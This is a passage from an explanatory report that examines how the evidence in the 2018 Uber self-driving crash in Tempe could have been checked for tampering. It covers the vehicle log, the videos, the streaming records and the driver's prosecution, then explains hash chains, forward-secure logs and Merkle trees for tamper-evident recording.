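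The first detection is harder to explain. Rounding could turn 5.6 seconds into 6, but it doesn't explain the speed of 43 mph. In the final timeline, the car accelerated from 35.1 mph at 9.9 seconds before impact to 44.1 mph at 5.8 seconds. At a steady rate, it would have passed 43 mph about 6.3 seconds before impact. Investigators may at first have counted an earlier sensor reading as the first detection. The car was also traveling at 43 mph when the emergency began, so someone may instead have copied the speed from the wrong row.

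The change about the alert matters most to the operator, although the alert came too late to help her and the video shows that she had already looked up. Readers can't tell from the two reports whether investigators found the alert in data they already had, or whether Uber later gave them more data or a different explanation. A dated note on each correction would have made this clear.

### The check against Volvo's modules

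Volvo's factory modules gave investigators their best check on Uber's log. Most of the data the modules held from around the impact also appeared in Uber's log. The NTSB compared the overlapping data and found the two records of the car's motion consistent. If someone at Uber had changed the speed or steering in the log after the crash, the new values would probably have conflicted with the modules' data.

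Evidence from the road also fits the log, which shows no hard braking before the crash. According to ABC15's *Arizona driver in deadly self-driving Uber crash could face charges* (2018), police found no skid marks or antilock-brake marks that would have indicated such braking.

Two matching records are weaker evidence of accuracy if both depend on the same sensor. The *Preliminary Report* lists wheel speed among the things Uber's navigation sensors monitored, so both speed records may have come from measurements of the same wheels, and a faulty measurement could have produced the same error in both. Comparing the records would still have exposed a later edit to either record.

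Investigators could not use Volvo's modules to confirm what Uber's software had perceived. The modules' data would have been the same whether the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, 2 seconds before, or never, as long as the car moved the same way. Investigators had only Uber's data for the software's detections, labels, predicted paths and internal decisions.

Investigators could still test whether those data were plausible. Green's *Death By Uber 1*, a human factors review of the crash, estimates that Herzberg walked about 35 feet between the first detection and the impact. Covering that distance in 5.6 seconds means walking at 6.3 feet per second, which Green considers the high end of normal walking speed. If someone had edited the log to show the first detection at the same spot but only 3 seconds before impact, the log would imply that she was moving at almost 12 feet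 per second, which is a run. But this test would not catch someone who also changed her recorded position.

All of Uber's Volvo test cars ran the same software version at the time. In principle, independent engineers could have done a stronger test by running the raw sensor data through a copy of that software and comparing the new labels with those in the log. Small timing differences might have prevented an exact match, but an invented detection time would probably have been noticeable. The automation report describes a playback of stored data, but not a rerun of this kind.

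### What the cameras confirmed

Police took the memory card from the camera below the rearview mirror before dawn the day after the crash, Wired reported. That camera recorded the operator and the road ahead, so it was almost certainly part of Uber's fleet-monitoring device. Uber employees helped police find the right footage, but police kept the card.

Uber gave the NTSB the fleet-monitoring data and video from the ADS's own cameras. Herzberg becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact in the forward views from both systems, and the NTSB found that the other details also match. Anyone at Uber who edited the footage would have had to change both videos in the same way, and comparing them with the card in police custody could still have exposed the edit.

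Counting the recordings also helps to check whether any are missing. The final report lists eleven cameras in the ADS and three in the fleet-monitoring device, but the preliminary report mentions only ten recorded views. The automation report says the near-range cameras were not in use, which probably explains the difference. If these were the four surround-view cameras, the remaining seven ADS cameras and the three fleet-monitoring cameras make ten.

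Police and the NTSB both measured where Vasquez was looking and got slightly different results. According to Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu*, the police report says she looked down until 0.5 seconds before the crash, while the NTSB puts it at about 1 second. Police found that she had looked down for 31 percent of the last 21 minutes and 48 seconds, according to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash 'Avoidable,' Driver's Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. The NTSB's figure was 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads. The two teams measured different periods and had to judge her gaze from video, so these small differences don't suggest that anyone altered the video.

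The cameras were less reliable evidence of how dark the road was, which people disputed publicly. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, police placed an officer with a bicycle along Herzberg's likely path. A second officer, driving toward the site at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators used the positions in Uber's log to calculate that nothing had blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg from the first detection onward. These findings show that a person could have seen Herzberg, but they don't confirm when Uber's software detected her.

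### The tablet data and the streaming records

Uber's tablet data contradicted Vasquez's claim that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. Her last recorded use began 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, when the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet, and soon switched the automation back on. Uber supplied the data as numbers and as a video of everything the tablet had displayed and every action she had taken on it.

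Uber stood to benefit from evidence that the safety driver had not been doing her job when the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB's reports mention no copy of the tablet data from any source other than Uber. The inward-facing video was a partial check on that data. It showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet, before the trip and repeatedly looking there during it. But it could not confirm that she never touched the tablet because, according to the police report that ABC15 quoted, her hands were out of view when she looked down.

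The tablet data also could not show whether she had looked at the screen without touching it. According to the preliminary report, she said in her interview only that she had been monitoring the interface, which the absence of touches doesn't disprove. Green reports another account, in which she was only listening to a show on one phone while watching work messages in Slack on another. The tablet data can't be used to check that account, but app records from her work phone might have helped.

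Evidence about the show came from outside Uber. Police sent warrants to YouTube, Netflix and Hulu. YouTube and Netflix found no activity around the time of the crash, but Hulu reported that *The Voice* had been streaming on Vasquez's account. The NTSB examined the records police had obtained, which covered 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. Phoenix New Times reported that Vasquez had told police she had not been using either phone.

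Hulu had no obvious stake in the crash, and neither Uber nor Vasquez controlled its servers. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes when it crashed, so it had entered them at about 9:19. The streaming began roughly three minutes before then and ended about a minute after the crash, so a difference of a few seconds between Hulu's clock and the car's would not change the conclusion.

The records are less precise than those times suggest. The NTSB describes the streaming as continual, but Hulu measured playback from inconsistent signals called heartbeats. According to ABC15, the user might have paused the show, switched apps or lost the connection. The records are therefore good evidence that the show was playing during the trip, but weaker evidence that it was playing at impact. They also can't show whether Vasquez was watching, so the case that she was depends on combining them with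 the video of her gaze.

### The Volvo and Uber simulations

Volvo and Uber each simulated the crash with a different system in control, and each had a reason to want a good result. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off during automated driving. Volvo modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the forward-facing video. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

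The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Its results also look slightly better than the system's stated limits would suggest. According to the NTSB, the system's pedestrian detection worked at speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was going between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 15 mph. Slowing for the turn could account for part of the difference between that speed and the simulated results.

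NTSB investigators asked Uber how its later software changes would have affected the crash. According to the NTSB's automation report, Uber responded with a simulation that ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, started to brake with more than 4 seconds left, and prevented the crash.

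Uber supplied the sensor data, wrote the software, ran the test and reported the result. Its engineers had also removed the one-second pause, kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Since these changes addressed the faults that appeared in Tempe, success in this one scenario is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different one.

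The result also made Uber's earlier software look bad, because if the new version could recognise Herzberg from the same sensor data, the sensors had collected enough information in time and the old software had failed to use it.

### How police and Uber handled the data

Wired reported that a police officer at the scene told Uber's representatives that the car and its recordings were evidence and that altering them would be a crime. Police towed the car to their facility and obtained warrants for its data. This made it hard to tamper with the car's storage unnoticed, but the police still needed Uber's help to read the data.

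About half a dozen employees of Uber's self-driving group came to Tempe from other offices. Officers stood by in the police garage while Uber downloaded the data. An officer who doesn't know the system can see who is working on the car but can't tell whether they have copied every relevant file. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, told Wired that everyone needed Uber to share its findings because the software was proprietary.

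Three days after the crash, Uber presented preliminary findings to Tempe police, NHTSA and the NTSB. The next day, police used the crash car for their visibility test. Starting a car can cause its computers to write new data, sometimes over old data. Uber had already presented its findings, so it had probably copied what it needed by then. A custody log with the time of each download and each use of the car would remove the uncertainty.

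A forensic examiner would normally copy the storage exactly before anyone analysed it, then compute a hash of the copy. The automation report mentions no forensic copy, hash or chain of custody (a record of who held the evidence and when). The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* does mention a chain of custody, but for drug tests of Uber's employees. Police may have kept custody records that the NTSB did not include in these reports.

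The police did provide a hash for another file. Harris (2019) requested the police report on the crash in *Uber Herzberg crash report March 2018*, a public-records request, and the police sent a redacted PDF with a 64-character hash. The hash was the same when they sent the file again. It covers only the PDF, not the crash data described in it.

The NTSB's reports also describe Uber's contribution differently. The automation report says Uber provided a "data summary of relevant events". The final report describes a "comprehensive dataset" that covered preparation for the trip and all 39 minutes on public roads. Uber may have provided the summary first and the rest later, or the NTSB may have described the same material in two ways. If investigators had only a summary, Uber had decided which events were relevant.

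The group responsible for the automation report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. The group that examined Uber's operations and safety culture included no one from Volvo, whose interests differed from Uber's. Its only members were an NTSB investigator and the same Uber executive.

### Signs for and against alteration

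Uber had both a motive to alter the data and access to them. Wired reported that a technical program manager phoned the Tempe detective leading the case and told him not to trust Uber to be totally forthcoming. The caller was worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame and that Uber's disregard for risk would be overlooked. The call is a reason to doubt Uber's openness, but Wired's account of it does not mention altered data.

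The best evidence that the log wasn't altered is how bad it made Uber look. Someone changing it to protect the company would probably have made the first detection later. That would have seemed plausible, because Tempe's police chief had said publicly soon after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving. Within three days, Uber told investigators that its system had recognised Herzberg and done nothing to avoid her. The data later showed that the software had tracked her for more than five seconds without ever identifying her as a pedestrian.

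This evidence is limited because more than 1,000 people worked in Uber's self-driving group, and many of them could have known about faults such as the one-second pause, so hiding them would have been risky. The log also helped Uber in one respect, because it was consistent with Uber's argument at that same meeting that avoiding Herzberg had been Vasquez's job. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not Uber.

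Volvo's data matched the record of the car's motion, so it is very unlikely that anyone altered that record. No outside record could confirm the detections and labels, but it seems unlikely that anyone altered them, mainly because they were so damaging to Uber. Investigators had much less protection against omissions. If Uber had left out a diagnostic file that investigators did not know existed, Volvo's modules, the video and Hulu's records would not have revealed the omission.

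## The Uber crash video and the prosecution of the safety driver

People judged the crash from a short video long before the NTSB published anything from Uber's log. The road ahead looked almost black until Herzberg appeared in front of the car, so the crash seemed unavoidable. A second view showed Vasquez looking down, then up in alarm, which suggested that Vasquez was to blame.

### The released clip

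The clip became public on March 21, 2018, three days after the crash. Because it includes a view of the operator, it almost certainly came from Uber's fleet-monitoring device, whose memory card police already held.

Most accounts say Tempe police released the clip. Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) says Uber did, and a caption in the same newspaper's *Prosecutor* (2019) names both. Police had their own copy and didn't need Uber's permission to publish it, but the footage came from a camera that Uber had chosen and installed.

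Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, saw the footage before the public did. The day after the crash, she told the San Francisco Chronicle that a person or a computer would have struggled to avoid Herzberg because "she came from the shadows right into the roadway". Many people had therefore heard her explanation two days before they saw the dark footage. Tempe's investigators later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

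According to the NTSB, Herzberg's shoes become visible first, about 2 seconds before impact, followed by the wheel rims of her bicycle. The car was about 125 feet from the point of impact when her shoes appeared. A driver who could see no farther than that would have had very little time to react.

### How far away a driver could have seen her

In the police visibility trial described earlier, an officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB noted that the trial did not reproduce the positions of the car and Herzberg on the night of the crash. The colleague was already on the road, just off the median curb. Uber's speed data imply that when Uber's car was 637 feet away, it was more than 10 seconds from the impact, and Herzberg had probably not yet left the median.

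Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later made a similar objection in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* (July 2021). They argued that plants on the median would have hidden Herzberg at that point, and that the officer knew where to look. Both are good reasons not to treat 637 feet as the distance at which Vasquez should have seen her. But they don't make the video more reliable, because the NTSB calculated that nothing blocked the view from 350 feet onward. NTSB investigators also visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility "considerably greater than depicted" in the recording.

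Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, also doubted the video. After reviewing the case, she wrote in March 2019 that it "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred". She asked for an expert to work out what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, and when.

Tempe police hired Wolf Technical Services, an Indiana firm, which studied the lighting that July. The firm concluded that the street lamps gave two to three times the light a driver with normal vision needs to see colour and fine detail. It estimated that Vasquez could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even with the headlights off. The estimate describes only the lighting. At 44 mph, a car takes about 26 seconds to cover 1,700 feet, and Herzberg would not have been on the road that early.

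Wolf Technical Services also concluded that every street lamp had been working on the night of the crash. The NTSB, citing police, reported that one of the six nearby lamps was out. The two accounts cannot both be right, but the lamp stood 158 feet beyond the crash site, so it probably made little difference to how well a driver could see Herzberg.

| Source | Distance | What the distance describes |
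|---|---|---|
| Forward-facing video | About 125 feet | Herzberg first becomes visible in the recording |
| Tempe police, adjusted figure | 143 feet | An average driver who is not expecting a pedestrian notices her |
| NTSB, as Kratter and Morrison cite it | 243 feet | An attentive operator coming out of the curve notices her |
| NTSB, line of sight | 350 feet | Nothing blocks the view when the car's radar first detects her |
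| Tempe police, visibility trial | 637 feet | An officer who knows where to look sees a stand-in |
| Wolf Technical Services | 1,700 feet | The street lighting is good enough to recognise a person |

The police's adjusted figure is only slightly longer than the video's because it allows for the time a surprised driver takes to notice someone. The video's figure reflects only what one camera could record, and an attentive person would have had a much better view.

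### How an unaltered video can mislead

A camera can make a lit road look dark without anyone editing the file. The first cause is exposure, the amount of light the camera collects for each frame. A camera generally uses one exposure for the whole picture. If that exposure suits the street lamps and the road in the headlights, a person in a dark coat outside the headlights may reflect too little light for the sensor to tell her from the background. Human eyes adapt to the dark and can handle a wider range of brightness in a single scene.

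A wide-angle lens also limits detail, because it covers more of the road but makes distant objects small. If a camera records 1,280 pixels across a 120-degree view, it has about 11 pixels per degree. A person 5.5 feet tall and 350 feet away fills about 0.9 degrees, so she is only about 10 pixels high. Someone with good eyesight can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree across, and would see her in roughly five times as much detail.

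Compression can then remove some of what the sensor recorded, because video software makes files smaller by discarding small differences in brightness that viewers are unlikely to notice, many of them in dark areas. The difference between a faint figure and the dark median behind it is of this kind. Uploading the clip to a website usually compresses it again, and converting it to another format can darken it if the software misreads the brightness scale.

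The NTSB said the video differed from the view from the driver's seat because of the night-time conditions, the camera's resolution and the quality of its lens. Wolf Technical Services tried to find out why the footage "was so underexposed" but could not. Uber did not answer Phoenix New Times' questions about it.

About a week after the crash, Phoenix New Times filmed the site at the same time of night with a GoPro, and the road looked much brighter than in Uber's video. This footage is weak evidence on its own, because a GoPro can make a dark scene look brighter than it would to a driver. It carries more weight because NTSB investigators had viewed the site in person and reached the same conclusion.

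Hashing the video the moment the camera saved it would not have exposed this problem.

### The decision not to charge Uber

Polk had the case because Bill Montgomery, the county attorney for Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had declared a conflict of interest over his office's previous work with Uber. In the letter where she questioned the video, Polk also wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She reasoned that Montgomery no longer had a conflict because Uber no longer faced charges, so she returned the case to his office to consider charges against Vasquez.

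Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB published its final report, which blamed Uber's safety culture for much of what went wrong. She wrote that her office had thoroughly reviewed all the evidence presented to it. A company can contribute to a death through poor safety practices without committing a crime, so her decision is consistent with the NTSB's findings. But no criminal court examined Uber's conduct or required the company to show that its data was complete.

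A civil trial might have done so, but Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. Kratter and Morrison argued that Uber settled to avoid discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. They offered no evidence of Uber's motive beyond the timing and the money. Companies also settle to avoid bad publicity or a large award, though an early settlement prevents discovery whatever the reason.

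### The indictment and the defence's claims about Uber

In August 2020 a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In Arizona the charge requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and decides whether there is enough evidence for a charge. Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back for a new decision, arguing that prosecutors and a police detective had misled the jurors and withheld evidence that favoured her.

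They wrote that Uber had worked "hand-in-glove" with Tempe police from the first night, and that police had "delegated much of the investigation" to the company. In support, they said that Uber's representatives, including its law-enforcement liaison, had come to the scene, and that police considered the company's help essential because its technology was new and proprietary. They also cited the detective's testimony that he had met Uber's senior managers but not its engineers. According to the motion, he had not reviewed Volvo's data either.

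Wired reported that Uber employees downloaded the car's data in the police garage. This supports the claim that police depended on Uber, but it does not show that Uber controlled their conclusions. *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, in Phoenix New Times, reports that Tempe police rejected the criticism and said they stood behind their investigation.

Kratter and Morrison also argued that Tempe had its own reason to blame Vasquez, since the city, the state and Uber all wanted to avoid liability. This argument has some support. Phoenix New Times reported that members of Herzberg's family had filed claims seeking $10 million each from the city and the state. Tempe's police department was therefore investigating a crash that the city could have had to pay for.

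According to the lawyers, the Uber manager who had warned a Tempe detective not to trust the company did so in a recorded 48-minute call. He said he had access to documents that would support his account, which the recording alone can't confirm. The lawyers wrote that the detective never asked for the documents and that they had found no police report of the call. They also wrote that the NTSB appeared to have used the caller's information, but Phoenix New Times found no clear sign of this in the NTSB's report.

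The detective told the grand jury that an average person could have stopped in time, and that he always used the longest published reaction time. The longest time in his report was 1.25 seconds, but according to defence lawyers Kratter and Morrison, he based his conclusion about stopping on half a second.

The lawyers were right that whether the car could have stopped in time depends on the driver's reaction time. The detective assumed a speed of 43.5 mph, a braking distance of 68.5 feet and a driver who noticed Herzberg from 143 feet away. If the driver takes half a second to react, the car travels about 32 feet before braking and stops after about 100 feet, short of Herzberg. If the driver takes 1.25 seconds, the car travels about 80 feet before braking, needs about 148 feet to stop and hits her at roughly 12 mph.

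But they were wrong to argue that using the NTSB's distance of 243 feet would have led to "a completely different conclusion" from the detective's. It would have strengthened his conclusion, because a car that needs 148 feet to stop would have stopped about 95 feet short of Herzberg, even with the slower reaction. They were also wrong to call Moir's early statement similar to the NTSB's conclusion, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

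The video contradicts the defence on a smaller point. Kratter and Morrison wrote that Herzberg's bicycle had no headlight, but the NTSB saw a small one in the footage. It appeared to be on, though it was barely visible because it pointed across the road instead of toward the car.

### Which phone Vasquez was looking at

Prosecutors said Vasquez had been watching *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it, and that when she looked down she was reading work messages on a different phone. The two sides disagreed about which phone lay near her right knee, where she kept looking.

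Police had taken two LG phones from her, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a gold one. They copied data from both with Cellebrite, a phone extraction tool, and found the Hulu app only on the personal phone. Kratter and Morrison said the inward-facing video showed her taking out the black phone before the trip and putting it near her knee. After the crash, she picked up the gold phone from what looked like the passenger seat and made a call. Call records from the gold phone matched the calls she made then.

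If the lawyers described the footage correctly, this is good evidence that the phone near her knee was not the one streaming the show. It also gives her a reason to look down because, according to the lawyers, Uber required operators to follow Slack messages while they were on the road. Citing an Uber document, the lawyers wrote that operators were also allowed to listen to streamed content as long as they didn't watch it. The NTSB, however, lists "no cell phone use" among Uber's safety policies for operators, and Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months before the crash. Nine of them lost their jobs.

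The defence's account also conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, but her lawyers placed both phones elsewhere. She also said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. People often misremember details after a traumatic event, but investigators had reason to doubt an explanation that differed from her own account.

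The safety driver's lawyers wrote in a footnote that both of her phones had Slack, but later said that her personal phone did not. They also said they believed that the 2018 version of Cellebrite could not detect Slack messages. If so, she could have been reading Slack messages even though the police extraction showed no Slack activity.

Phoenix New Times wrote that the defence's theory didn't fully explain why the driver kept looking down. Police thought she sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh as she did so, which would fit watching a show, listening to one, or reading a colleague's joke. The newspaper wrongly reported that she had looked down for 26 minutes during one loop. The NTSB put her longest glance at 26.5 seconds.

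Several records could have narrowed the dispute:

- **Slack's server records** could show when messages arrived and perhaps when her account marked them as read. Uber ran the workspace, so investigators would probably have needed Uber or Slack to supply them.
- **The work phone's usage history** could show whether its screen was on and which app was open. Phones may keep this history for only a short time, so investigators would have needed to copy it soon after the crash.
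- **The personal phone's usage history** could show whether Hulu was open on the screen or playing in the background, and whether the phone was sending sound to the car over Bluetooth.
- **The full-quality inward-facing video** could confirm the colour of the phone she placed near her knee.

The best test of the defence's explanation would have been to compare when Vasquez looked down with when new Slack messages arrived. According to the NTSB, she looked down 23 times in the nearly 3 minutes before the crash. The explanation would have been much more convincing if those glances had regularly followed new messages, and hard to believe if no messages had arrived.

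Clear proof that the safety driver was reading work messages would have changed how much of the blame was hers, though not the finding that she was looking away from the road. An operator who watches television breaks her employer's rules, but one who checks messages because her employer requires it might be acting as a reasonable person in that job would. Green made a related criticism on Visual Expert, the site that published Green's review of the crash. Green wrote that police had ignored how badly people perform when they only supervise a self-driving car, and that the NTSB described this problem well but then reached a conclusion that contradicted its own analysis.

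### The plea

Prosecutors had not replied to the motion when Phoenix New Times reported on it, and they declined to comment. The motion concerned whether the grand jury had heard a fair presentation, so a ruling on it would not have decided which phone Vasquez was looking at. The prosecution continued. Her lawyers later wrote to Rachel Mitchell, who had become the county attorney, and repeated their claim that Vasquez had been monitoring work messages, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*.

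In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Her plea doesn't establish that she was watching *The Voice*. Because there was no trial, no jury compared the phone records with the video or heard Uber's employees answer questions about the company's data.

### Whether anyone showed that the records were altered

None of these investigations or legal challenges produced evidence that anyone had altered the video or the log. The NTSB and Polk concluded that the video misrepresented what a driver could see, but neither accused anyone of changing it. Kratter and Morrison accused Uber of greed, dishonesty and steering the police, but did not allege that it had edited the video or the log or tampered with the car.

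The lawyers even used Uber's log to challenge the police. The detective had told the grand jury that Herzberg was crossing at about 3.5 mph. The lawyers pointed out that she had covered 33.5 feet in the last 5.6 seconds of the log, or about 4.1 mph, and suggested that she might have sped up to get across before the car. They also used the log's full list of changing labels to show how badly Uber's software had failed.

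Vasquez had more reason than anyone to expose a false log, so her lawyers' silence about whether it was false is some evidence, though limited, that it was genuine. The log helped her by showing Uber's mistakes, which gave her lawyers little reason to attack it. They also had no independent copy of the software's decisions to compare it with.

The video is easier to check because police kept the camera's memory card. Comparing the released clip with the original file would show whether anyone darkened the clip after it was recorded. If the original is just as dark, investigators could film the same road at night with the same camera model and settings to see whether the camera normally makes the road look that dark, a question Wolf Technical Services left unanswered.

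## Hash chains: what they detect and what they miss

In Tempe, investigators had no second copy of what Uber's software had detected and decided. A hash chain could have given them another way to check that record. In a hash chain, each log entry's hash also covers the previous hash, so changing one entry alters every later hash. The usefulness of this check depends on who can recompute the hashes.

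### How a chain works

The recorder starts from an agreed value. For each new entry, it joins the previous hash to the entry and hashes the two together:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far and their order. The recorder signs that hash, so one signature covers the whole log. To check the log, an investigator recomputes the chain from the start and compares the result with the signed hash.

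In a toy hash chain, each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new entry, and dividing by 997. The chain starts at 0, and the entries are four speeds in mph from a car that is slowing down.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes 43 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 31 × 0 + 44 = 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 45 | 31 × 44 + 45 = 1,409 | 412 | 412 |
| 43 | 31 × 412 + 43 = 12,815 | 851 | 848 |
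| 39 | 31 × 851 + 39 = 26,420 | 498 | 405 |

The recorder signs the chain's final value, 498. If someone later changes the entry 43 to 40, the final value becomes 405, which doesn't match the signed one. Deleting the 43 changes the final value to 847, and swapping the 45 and the 43 changes it to 632, so the chain also reveals missing and reordered entries.

The toy rule is not secure. With a little algebra, a company could find that the speeds 44, 44, 42 and 34 also end in 498, and use them to make its car appear to have hit someone at 34 mph instead of 39. Even a random change has about a 1 in 997 chance of going undetected. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, a number with 78 digits, and no known algebraic shortcut for finding other speeds that give the same result.

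### A company that can sign can also rewrite

Now suppose the record holder itself wants to change the 43 to a 40. It has the whole log and the signing key. It edits the entry, recomputes the last two hashes as 848 and 405, signs 405 and deletes the old version. An investigator who checks the new log gets 405 and finds a valid signature. Nothing in the file shows that the chain once ended in 498.

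A better hash function would not help, because the company computes every hash correctly. The investigator needs someone outside the company who saw 498 before the change. Without such a person, the chain protects the log only from people who can't use the key.

Some designers acknowledge this limit. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs produced by AI systems, has a hash-chained log whose administrator also controls the program that checks it. The paper concedes that this administrator could rewrite the log from any chosen point and recompute the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, raises the same objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud. CloudTrail's checks depend on trusting Amazon, an assumption that "fails when the operator is a disputing party", as the operator usually is after a self-driving crash.

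Cutting entries off the end is easier still, and the last entries before a crash matter most. If the recorder signs the hash after every entry, it has already signed the hash after entry 851. Someone without the key can delete the final 39 entries and present that older signature, and the log will pass every check.

### Keys that the recorder erases

Schneier and Kelsey proposed a way to protect old entries from someone who later takes over the recorder in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The recorder shares an initial secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses that key to compute a message authentication code (a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce) for the first entry's place in the chain. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old key, repeating this after every entry.

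Hashing is one-way, so nobody can recover an old key from a newer one. In the toy log, key 1 covers the 44, key 2 the 45, key 3 the 43 and key 4 the 39. An intruder who seizes the recorder after the fourth entry finds only key 5 and can use it to write a false fifth entry. Changing 43 to 40 would require keys 3 and 4, because the change alters the chain at both entries, but the recorder no longer holds either key. The trusted machine kept key 1, so it can derive all the others and check every code.

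However, the trusted machine has to check every code, not just the newest. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), describe an intruder who alters old entries, recomputes the chain and then adds a new entry with a valid code. If a visiting inspector asks the trusted machine to confirm only that last code, the altered log passes. The trusted machine detects the false entries when it receives the whole log and checks the older codes too.

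Engineers call this property forward security. It suits a common case in which a company runs its recorder honestly for years and is tempted to change the log only after a crash. By then, if a regulator holds the first key, the company no longer has the keys for the crash entries.

But the method works only if the recorder was trustworthy from the start. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control, and a manufacturer has control from the day it installs the software. It could program the recorder to keep a hidden copy of the first key, then use that copy to rewrite the whole log. If the trusted machine is the company's own server, the company already has the key. Regulators could inspect the software or require a secure chip that never releases its keys, an option covered later.

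### Detecting a missing tail

Erasing keys does not by itself stop truncation, the removal of the newest entries. Each code authenticates only its own entry and those before it, so the remaining codes are still valid after truncation. To detect the removal, the trusted machine would need the expected number of entries.

Schneier and Kelsey partly solved the problem by having the recorder write a closing entry and then erase its last key. If the closing entry is missing, someone may have deleted the end of the log. This works poorly for car crashes because a collision can cut the power before the recorder writes that entry. An investigator would expect a wrecked car's log to stop abruptly and could not tell whether it originally continued for another second.

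Ma and Tsudik proposed a running code instead. The recorder folds each new entry's code into a combined code and erases the separate ones. After four speeds, the file holds one code that covers all four. A forger who wants to remove the 39 without detection needs the combined code as it stood after the 43, which the recorder has overwritten.

A failed check shows that something changed, but not where. If one entry out of 100,000 is damaged, an investigator can no longer show that the other 99,999 are sound. Keeping old codes in the file would help locate the damage, but a forger could then restore an old code and delete every entry after it. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) instead save an encrypted copy of the running code from time to time. An auditor who shares the initial secret can use these copies to narrow down where the damage is, but an intruder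 can't reuse them. The design depends on nobody being able to recover a key once the computer has overwritten it.

Forward security has also failed in practice. Many Linux systems include a logging program called journald, which can seal its log with evolving keys at fixed intervals, for example every 15 minutes. Dörre and Ottenhues found in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023) that an intruder could forge entries for any past time, or cut off the end of the log, without the checking tool detecting it. The faults were in how journald used the cryptography, which was itself sound.

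Debian, an organisation that distributes Linux, lists the truncation flaw as unfixed in *CVE-2023-31438*, an entry in its public register of security flaws. The entry rates the flaw as unimportant and notes that journald's developers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability. A manufacturer's statement that its logs are "sealed" is therefore weak evidence of tamper resistance until someone outside the company has tried to break the seal. Even a perfect seal of this kind doesn't protect entries from the current interval, because the key for that interval is still on the machine. With 15-minute intervals, those entries could cover the whole crash.

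### Merkle trees

A chain is also slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to it, the company must supply every later entry or that entry's hash. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until a single top hash remains. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, which explains the public logs used to monitor website certificates, notes that changing any record alters the hashes at every level above it.

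The toy rule can build a small tree by combining a left value and a right value instead of an old hash and a new entry. The speeds 44 and 45 combine to 412, the speeds 43 and 39 combine to 375, and 412 and 375 combine to a top hash of 186. To prove that 43 is in the log, the company supplies only 39 and 412. The investigator combines 43 with 39 to get 375, combines 412 with 375 to get 186, and compares that with the signed top hash. If the entry were 40 instead of 43, the top hash would be 93.

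In a hash tree, doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof that an entry belongs to the log. About 20 hashes are therefore enough for a log of a million entries. A car writing ten entries a second would take almost 28 hours to produce that many. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), tested the method on 80 million entries. An average proof took about 3 kilobytes, while a plain chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes.

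They also trusted the recorder much less than Schneier and Kelsey did. In their design, the party that writes and signs the log may be dishonest from the start. Outside auditors keep the signed top hashes and challenge that party, which must answer with two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that an entry is present, as in the example with 43. An incremental proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one. In the toy tree, an auditor who received 412 after the first two entries later receives 375 and the new top hash, 186. Because 412 and 375 combine to 186, the first two entries have not changed.

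A dishonest company could still keep two trees, one with the 43 and one with the 40, and show police the top hash 186 and a regulator the top hash 93. Each tree would pass a check on its own. If the police and the regulator compare what they received, they have two signed, incompatible versions of the same log, which is strong evidence against the company. Crosby and Wallach therefore require at least one incorruptible auditor and a way for auditors to see one another's hashes. They also state that no one can detect tampering with a log that no one examines.

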